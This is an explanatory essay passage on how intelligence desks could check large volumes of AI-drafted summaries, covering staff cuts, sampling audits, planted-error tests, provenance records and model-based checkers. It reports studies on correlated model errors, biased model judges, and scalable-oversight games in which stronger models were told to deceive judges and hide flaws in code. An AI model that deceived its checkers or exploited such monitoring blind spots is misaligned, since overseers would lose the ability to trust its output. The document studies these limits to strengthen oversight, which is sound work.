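The NSA shed about 2,000 people in 2025, according to anonymous sources in Nextgov's *NSA has met 2,000-person workforce reduction goal, people familiar say* (2025). A Maryland state document had put the NSA's workforce at about 39,000 the year before, so the loss would be about 5 per cent.

The government classifies the exact size of these agencies, so outsiders cannot calculate an agency's output per reviewer. The staff totals also cover everyone from administrators to hackers, so an agency that lost 5 per cent of its staff could have lost no reviewers or a whole desk of them.

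A desk that runs close to capacity has little slack. If one of the ten reviewers leaves and the volume of work stays the same, the load rises from 83 to 93 per cent. For a reviewer who has her own queue and carries that load, the average wait rises from 5 times the length of a review to 12.5 times. If a second reviewer leaves, the desk has 48 reviewer-hours for 50 hours of work and has to shorten its reviews, even though the AI's output hasn't increased.

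ODNI, which sets the analytic standards, has shrunk the most proportionally. It had about 2,000 staff in January 2025 and about 1,300 by mid-June 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* then put it at little more than half its original size. On 28 July the acting director, Bill Pulte, announced a 30 per cent staff reduction and a fifth round of dismissals but did not say how many people were affected (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*).

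Some of these cuts may have reduced review only slightly. Many of the people who left in June and July were on loan from other agencies and went back to them, where they may still be checking analysis. The administration also argued that ODNI duplicated work. In August 2025, ODNI's *Fact Sheet* called its centres on foreign influence, weapons proliferation and cyber threats redundant because parts of the National Intelligence Council already covered the same subjects.

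But The Spokesman-Review reported that the council, which normally runs the review of joint assessments, then lost about 20 people, including the senior officers who oversaw analysis on Russia, China and Europe. These losses are the clearest public sign that the cuts have reached people whose job is review, and they weaken the argument that the council could take over the centres' work.

Jay Clayton, who became director after Pulte, has since asked some of the people ODNI let go to come back, according to Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026), which quotes NBC News. The CIA also says it has just taken in its largest class of operations officers in 20 years, according to MDZ's *Éxodo en la CIA*. Operations officers recruit spies, so they will probably add to the reports analysts have to read.

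### Training new reviewers

Experienced reviewers are hard to replace because they have to train their successors. If each trainee needs half an hour a day from an experienced reviewer, ten trainees would take 5 hours a day from the original desk and raise its load to 91 per cent. If each reviewer has her own queue, the wait would grow to 10 times the length of a review. Twenty trainees would use up all the desk's spare time. The desk therefore could not train all 40 of the people it needs for 1,000 summaries at the same time unless it shortened its reviews, which would set the trainees a poor example.

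A school could take over some of the teaching. In the same fact sheet, however, ODNI planned to close the National Intelligence University and move its intelligence programmes to the National Defense University, for an estimated saving of $40 million a year. The move would not necessarily reduce the amount of teaching, but trainees who took a general course would still have to learn a particular tool's usual errors on the job.

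If the desk took ten trainees a year and kept them all, it would have 50 reviewers after four years. The AI could probably draft 1,000 summaries a day as soon as someone changed a setting. To keep its reviews at 15 minutes each, the desk would have to limit the increase in the AI's output to about 200 summaries a day for each group of ten that finished training.

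## Ways to check more output without reading all of it

The imaginary desk has 50 hours a day to review 1,000 AI-drafted summaries, a fifth of the time full review would take. If its ten reviewers give every summary three minutes, they catch 16 of the 40 serious errors. These figures are still assumptions. Managers could instead use the time to sort the summaries by risk, read a random sample closely, or plant errors to see whether reviewers notice them, and they could hand some of the checking to software.

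### Sorting summaries by risk

A manager who uses risk tiers gives higher-risk summaries more review. In *Generative AI for FFRDCs*, Maiya (2025) recommends that research centres working for the American government involve experts according to the risk of the task, but offers no measurements.

In the simplest scheme, reviewers spend 15 minutes on each of the 200 riskiest summaries and nobody reads the other 800. Reviewers catch 75 per cent of the errors in what they read, so this scheme catches more than spending three minutes on every summary only if the 200 contain at least 22 of the 40 errors. A random 200 would contain about 8. The riskiest 200 might contain 22 if most errors came from a known weakness, such as badly translated phone calls.

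A manager can also rank summaries by how much harm an error would do. A summary of a leader's intentions may be no more likely to contain an error than a summary of a shipping schedule, but the error would matter more. Ranking by harm may let more errors through in total and still leave readers better off. The manager has to decide whether the aim is to reduce the number of errors or the harm they do, because a simple count of errors could make a good harm-based ranking look like a failure.

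She also has to decide who assigns the tier. The drafting model could score its own summaries with little extra work, but if it has misread a source, it may rate the faulty summary as safe. The analyst who asked for the summary knows what it is for, but she has a deadline, and a low tier gets the summary to her sooner. Her deadline wouldn't affect a fixed rule, such as putting every summary that names a possible target in the top tier, but a rule covers only the dangers someone foresaw. The desk could combine these methods by letting anyone raise a tier and requiring a manager's approval to lower one.

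None of this helps with a summary that becomes important later. Hardly anyone would have put the West Midlands question about a football club's last visit in a high tier. The desk could catch such cases by reviewing a summary again when its use changes. Each unread summary would carry a label, and anyone who wanted to cite it in a report for officials would first have to send it for review. If analysts cited 5 per cent of the 800 unread summaries, the 40 extra reviews would take 10 hours a day. To keep those hours free, the desk would have to start with the 160 riskiest summaries instead of 200. The label also has to stay with the text when someone copies and pastes it, and it doesn't stop an official from reading an unchecked summary and acting on it directly.

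### Auditing a random sample

In a sampling audit, reviewers closely check a random part of the output to estimate the error rate of the whole. Suppose a share *p* of all summaries contains a serious error. The chance that *n* random summaries contain none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were 3/*n*, that chance would be about 5 per cent, so a clean sample is good evidence that the true rate is lower. Statisticians call this the rule of three:

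> if *n* random items show no error, the error rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95 per cent confidence

A sample of 900 with no errors therefore supports an error rate below 0.33 per cent, which the desk needs to let through no more errors than it did at its original volume. Reviewing 900 summaries over five days means 180 a day and 45 hours of review, which leaves 5 hours for everything else.

Sampling is attractive because the review time doesn't grow with output. The desk would still need to check only 900 summaries if the AI produced 50,000 in a week instead of 5,000. It could also spread the sample over five weeks and spend 9 hours a day on review, though it would then take longer to notice a small change.

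An audit corrects only the errors in the sample. Even if reviewers find no errors in it, the week's 5,000 summaries could include about 15 faulty ones, whose readers would receive no correction. At the desk's current error rate of 4 per cent, the sample would contain about 36 errors and the unread summaries about 164 more.

The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every error they read. If they catch only a share *d* of the errors, the bound becomes 3 ÷ (*n* × *d*). If they catch 75 per cent, a sample of 900 with no errors found supports an error rate below 0.44 per cent. They might catch only 20 per cent of missing alternative explanations, in which case the same result supports a rate below 1.7 per cent for those errors. If they never notice a certain kind of error, the audit provides no evidence about how often it occurs.

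An audit's result applies only to the system that produced the sample. The Israeli army's check of Lavender's names, for example, gave officers little information about the names added when commanders lowered the threshold. So the desk would have to start a new audit whenever it changed its model, its instructions to the model or its mix of sources.

Checking for missed items requires a separate audit. In the earlier triage example, software set aside 9,700 items, of which 20 were relevant. A random sample of 900 would contain fewer than two of those, on average. If it contained none, as many as 32 relevant items could still be among the 9,700. Since the software had flagged 80 relevant items, an analyst could conclude only that it had found at least 71 per cent of the relevant material. Glancing at each sampled item for a minute would take 15 hours, which is worthwhile because her daily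 work can't give her this evidence.

### Auditing every FBI search for an American

When Congress renewed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2024, it required the Justice Department to audit every search FBI staff make for a particular American in data collected under the law. Section 702 lets agencies collect the electronic communications of foreigners abroad without individual court orders, as NEPM's *Why Congress is fighting over a central tool of American surveillance* (2026) explains. The data includes Americans' messages because foreigners sometimes write to people in the United States.

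The numbers below come from The Record, a news site, for 2021 to 2023, Newsday (2025) for 2024, and Nextgov's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) for the latest figure. The hours are how long an audit would take if each search needed 15 minutes, as a summary does on the imaginary desk.

| Year | FBI searches for Americans | Audit hours at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
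| 2021 | 2,964,643 | 741,000 |
| 2022 | 119,383 | 29,800 |
| 2023 | 57,094 | 14,300 |
| 2024 | 5,518 | 1,380 |
| 2025 | 7,413 | 1,850 |

The number had already fallen by 98 per cent before Congress passed the audit requirement, so the requirement cannot have caused most of the drop. It may have contributed to the further fall in 2024. In 2025 the number rose by about a third, which ODNI described as a slight increase.

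If an auditor works 6 hours a day for 230 days a year, auditing the searches of 2021 would have taken about 540 people, while one person could have audited those of 2024. Full auditing became practical because the FBI searched much less often, and an AI desk could make full review practical in the same way by producing fewer summaries. Checking whether a search followed the rules, as the FBI's auditors do, is also simpler than checking whether a summary is true.

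Unrecorded searches could escape both the audit and the annual count, as *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a Homeland Security Newswire commentary hostile to the programme, points out. This gap matters for AI as well. In a ruling that remains undisclosed, the secret court that supervises the programme criticised the government for using filter tools to find Americans' messages without recording this as a search. Few details are public, but if staff used the filters widely, the published numbers are too low and the fall may have been smaller than it looks.

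Kash Patel, the FBI's director, has told Congress that the bureau's searches are more than 99 per cent compliant and that it runs a "continuous double audit" of them. Both claims could be true of the searches the bureau records and still leave out any it doesn't. Similarly, a reviewer on the AI desk could draw a random sample of the drafting tool's output and still miss anything analysts had copied from a chatbot.

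Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continues under a one-year court certification that runs until 17 March 2027, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* (2026) describes a bill the House passed in April. It would require ODNI to conduct a monthly review of every FBI search for an American, and an FBI lawyer, instead of a supervisor, to approve each search. At the 2025 rate, ODNI's reduced staff would have about 620 searches a month to review. The Senate voted 52 to 47 in June against taking up the bill.

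### Planting errors to test reviewers

Airport security managers have long tested screeners' attention with software that inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener reports it, she sees a message that it was a test, and if she lets the bag pass, the software records a miss. Managers learn her detection rate without waiting for a real weapon, and she sees threats often enough to keep looking for them.

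An intelligence desk could do the same with false statements. Someone would alter a sound summary by adding or removing a "not", changing "probably" to "very likely", or deleting the only report that contradicted its conclusion, and then put it in a reviewer's queue. If each of the ten reviewers received one altered summary a day, the desk would have 100 results in two weeks, enough to estimate its overall detection rate to within about 10 percentage points. An equally precise estimate for each reviewer would take 20 weeks. Across the desk, reviewing the altered summaries would take 2.5 hours a day, and writing them would take another 3.3 hours at 20 minutes each.

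The hardest part of planting errors is choosing them. Changing a date takes a minute, but planting a neglected alternative requires someone who knows the subject well enough to remove an explanation whose absence a good analyst would notice. If the desk plants mostly wrong dates, its reviewers will learn to look for those and their scores will rise, while their skill at spotting a weak argument stays the same or declines. One remedy is to reuse real errors from earlier audits and report a separate detection rate for each type.

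An analyst might quote an invented intercept before the reviewer reaches it, a risk that doesn't arise with an invented weapon that disappears from the screen as soon as the test ends. The desk would therefore have to plant errors only in copies that nobody outside the review queue can open, and show the reviewer the correct version immediately after each test.

Planting errors may also raise the share of errors that reviewers catch. If reviewers read 200 summaries a day and 10 contain planted errors, they meet errors in about 9 per cent of summaries instead of 4. Some of the experiments suggest that people catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, so the rate measured in tests may be higher than the rate on an ordinary day. If the tests never stop, though, the extra alertness is a benefit. Managers should also count the sound summaries that reviewers reject, because otherwise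 a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

The desk can check these results against real errors by having two people review the same summaries separately. If one finds 30 errors and the other finds 24 of those 30, the second reviewer's detection rate is about 80 per cent. This estimate is too high if both overlook the same kinds of error. Having a second reviewer also doubles the review time for that batch.

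### Tracing each claim to its source

A provenance record links each claim in a summary to its source and to the person or model that produced the claim. In the system The Cipher Brief proposes, every item carries its source, the action the software took to find it, and each decision an analyst made about it. The record has to log actions by the software and the analyst as they happen, rather than rely on a model's later account of its reasoning.

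Such a record makes some checks automatic. Software can verify within seconds that a cited intercept exists and contains the date, name or figure given in the summary. In an example from Maiya, a language model takes the sentence "He was going 35 mph" and puts the number and the unit into separate fields. A simple program could then search the sentence for both. Checking that the source exists would have caught the invented match against West Ham, because there was no source to open.

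Checking whether a source supports a whole sentence is harder. An intercept may contain the words "boats", "June" and "northern port" even though the official says the boats will not arrive in June. Software needs a language model to detect the difference, and the model can make mistakes too.

Suppose 16 of the 40 serious errors are invented sources or figures, 14 are misread sources, and 10 are bad inferences or omissions. If automated checks catch all of the first group, half of the second and none of the third, they remove 23 errors using little staff time, which is more than the reviewers catch at three minutes each. The remaining 17 errors take a person longest to find.

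Even an accurate citation can support a wrong inference. A summary may cite a satellite picture from 9 March that shows a longer pier and conclude that missile boats are coming, when the navy built the pier for a ferry. The source may also be wrong. The target database listed the school in Minab as a military site, so software that compared a target list with the database would have found a match. Two citations may also lead back to the same port official, whom two agencies interviewed separately, and a program that counts citations would count his account twice.

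The wording of the result therefore matters, because users already tend to trust text because it has citations, and a green tick marked "verified" would make this worse. If the label is "Quotation found in source", the reviewer can see exactly what the software has done and decide for herself what follows from it.

Provenance can eventually help check inferences too. The Cipher Brief suggests recording each analyst's probability when she makes the judgment and scoring it once the outcome is known. A Brier score is the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. An analyst who gave the boats a 65 per cent chance of arriving scores 0.12 if they arrive and 0.42 if they do not. At 95 per cent she would score 0.0025 or 0.90. Lower is better, so repeatedly overstating likelihood will raise a desk's average score. The results arrive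 months after the reports, and the article acknowledges that its approach doesn't yet have a long track record.

In an article published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, Schlickenmaier makes a broader case for rebuilding intelligence work around software. He argues that faster technological change is adding to the pressure on agencies to radically alter how they meet their customers' demands. He describes six forms of "software-defined intelligence" and proposes investments and policy changes to bring it about. If an agency adopts his proposals, the details of its checking software will matter more, because a fault in one automated rule, or a repair to it, would affect every summary at once.

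### Using models to check models

A second model can check each summary against its sources and list possible faults, so that reviewers read only the summaries it flags. Suppose this checker flags 60 per cent of the faulty summaries and 5 per cent of the sound ones. Reviewers would receive 24 faulty summaries and 48 false alarms, which would take 18 hours to read at 15 minutes each. If they spent the remaining 32 hours on a random selection of the unflagged summaries, they would catch about 20 of the 40 errors, compared with 16 if they spent three minutes on every summary.

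If the checker flags only 30 per cent of the faulty summaries, the same plan catches about 12 errors, fewer than the desk would have caught without the checker. A checker is therefore less useful the more of the drafter's mistakes it shares.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice tests to measure how often models make the same mistakes. In results from 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In another set of results, from 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Part of this agreement arises because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Even so, a model checking another's work will miss the errors they share.

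Models from the same company agreed more often, which is a reason to buy the drafter and the checker from different suppliers. But Kim and colleagues found that accurate models shared more errors even when their companies and designs differed. When the researchers used one model to grade others, it overrated weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. It also underrated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

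Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a more refined measure of shared error on an older one, which is easy to work through. Suppose a drafter and a checker each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81 per cent of the questions and both wrong on 1 per cent, so their results would match on 82 per cent. The older measure compares the actual match with this baseline:

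> similarity = (actual match − expected match) ÷ (1 − expected match)

If their results actually match on 91 per cent of questions, the similarity is 0.09 ÷ 0.18, or 0.5. Both models are then wrong on 5.5 per cent of questions, so the checker is also wrong on 55 per cent of the questions the drafter got wrong. If their errors were independent, that figure would be 10 per cent. Goel and colleagues' version also accounts for which wrong answer each model gives and the probability it assigns to each option. Across 130 models, they found that similarity rose with ability.

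Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge answers from 39 others without an answer key. A large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of those from another company's Llama model, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51 per cent to 41. The judges favoured models similar to themselves even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

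Those models are now old, but the problem persists in newer ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested a panel of ten judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between any two judges' errors. The panel provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. A standard formula for correlated votes gives the same result:

> effective number of judges = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation)

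At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones, so an agency that doubled its panel from ten to twenty would gain very little. Adding a different type of software may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, another kind of machine judge, at scoring work against written criteria. The language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The comparison covers only two decision models, and some of the apparent errors may reflect disagreement among the human raters.

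In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks a winner. One might argue that the longer pier is for missile boats and the other that it is for a ferry. Each model is meant to expose the weak points in the other's case, so that the judge can settle a question she could not have answered alone.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how well weaker models can supervise stronger ones in debates and three other games. It uses a rating scale borrowed from chess, on which a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games out of eleven. When the supervised model was 400 points ahead in general ability, oversight of the debate succeeded an estimated 51.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a judge tossing a coin. In a game where the stronger model hid a flaw in a computer program, the estimate was 10 per cent.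 Both estimates are for oversight with the best number of intermediate checkers, each supervising a somewhat stronger model.

The figures are probably too pessimistic for an intelligence desk. Engels and colleagues told the stronger models to deceive, whereas most errors in summaries are ordinary mistakes, and an agency can use a checker as capable as its drafter. In their main debate test, more capable judges did better, and debaters did not become harder to judge as they became more capable. But the checker could fall behind the drafter if an agency adopted new drafting models quickly and took a year to approve each new checker.

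Debate also takes reviewers' time. Reading a five-minute exchange about each of 1,000 daily summaries would take 83 hours. Debate makes more sense for a few disputed judgments, where the analyst would otherwise have to think up the opposing case herself.

Both Hossain and colleagues and Kim and colleagues recommend testing machine judges against examples with known answers. The desk's sampling audits would supply these. The desk could run the checker on the audited summaries and count how many of the confirmed errors it flags. This would be a better guide than a test with planted errors, because the drafting model made the confirmed errors itself. The desk would still learn nothing about errors that both the checker and the auditors miss.

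### Dividing up the 50 hours

The desk could combine these methods, with the citation checks running on every summary before anyone reads it. Here is one way to spend a day:

| Use of reviewers' time | Summaries | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries that the machine checker flags | 72 | 18 |
| High-tier summaries, and low-tier ones that someone wants to cite | 68 | 17 |
| Random audit | 36 | 9 |
| Planted errors, including the time to write them | 10 | 6 |

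This leaves 824 summaries a day that no person reads, but the desk would know roughly how many of them are wrong and how many errors its reviewers catch.

The daily audit would also quickly show if a new model were much worse. If 4 per cent of summaries had a serious error that the auditors could recognise, a random sample of 36 would contain no such errors on about 23 per cent of days, and three clean days in a row would happen only about 1 per cent of the time. Managers would need to decide beforehand what error rate would make them reduce the tool's output, and who could order the reduction, because by the time a bad result came in, readers would be used to receiving 1,000 summaries a day.
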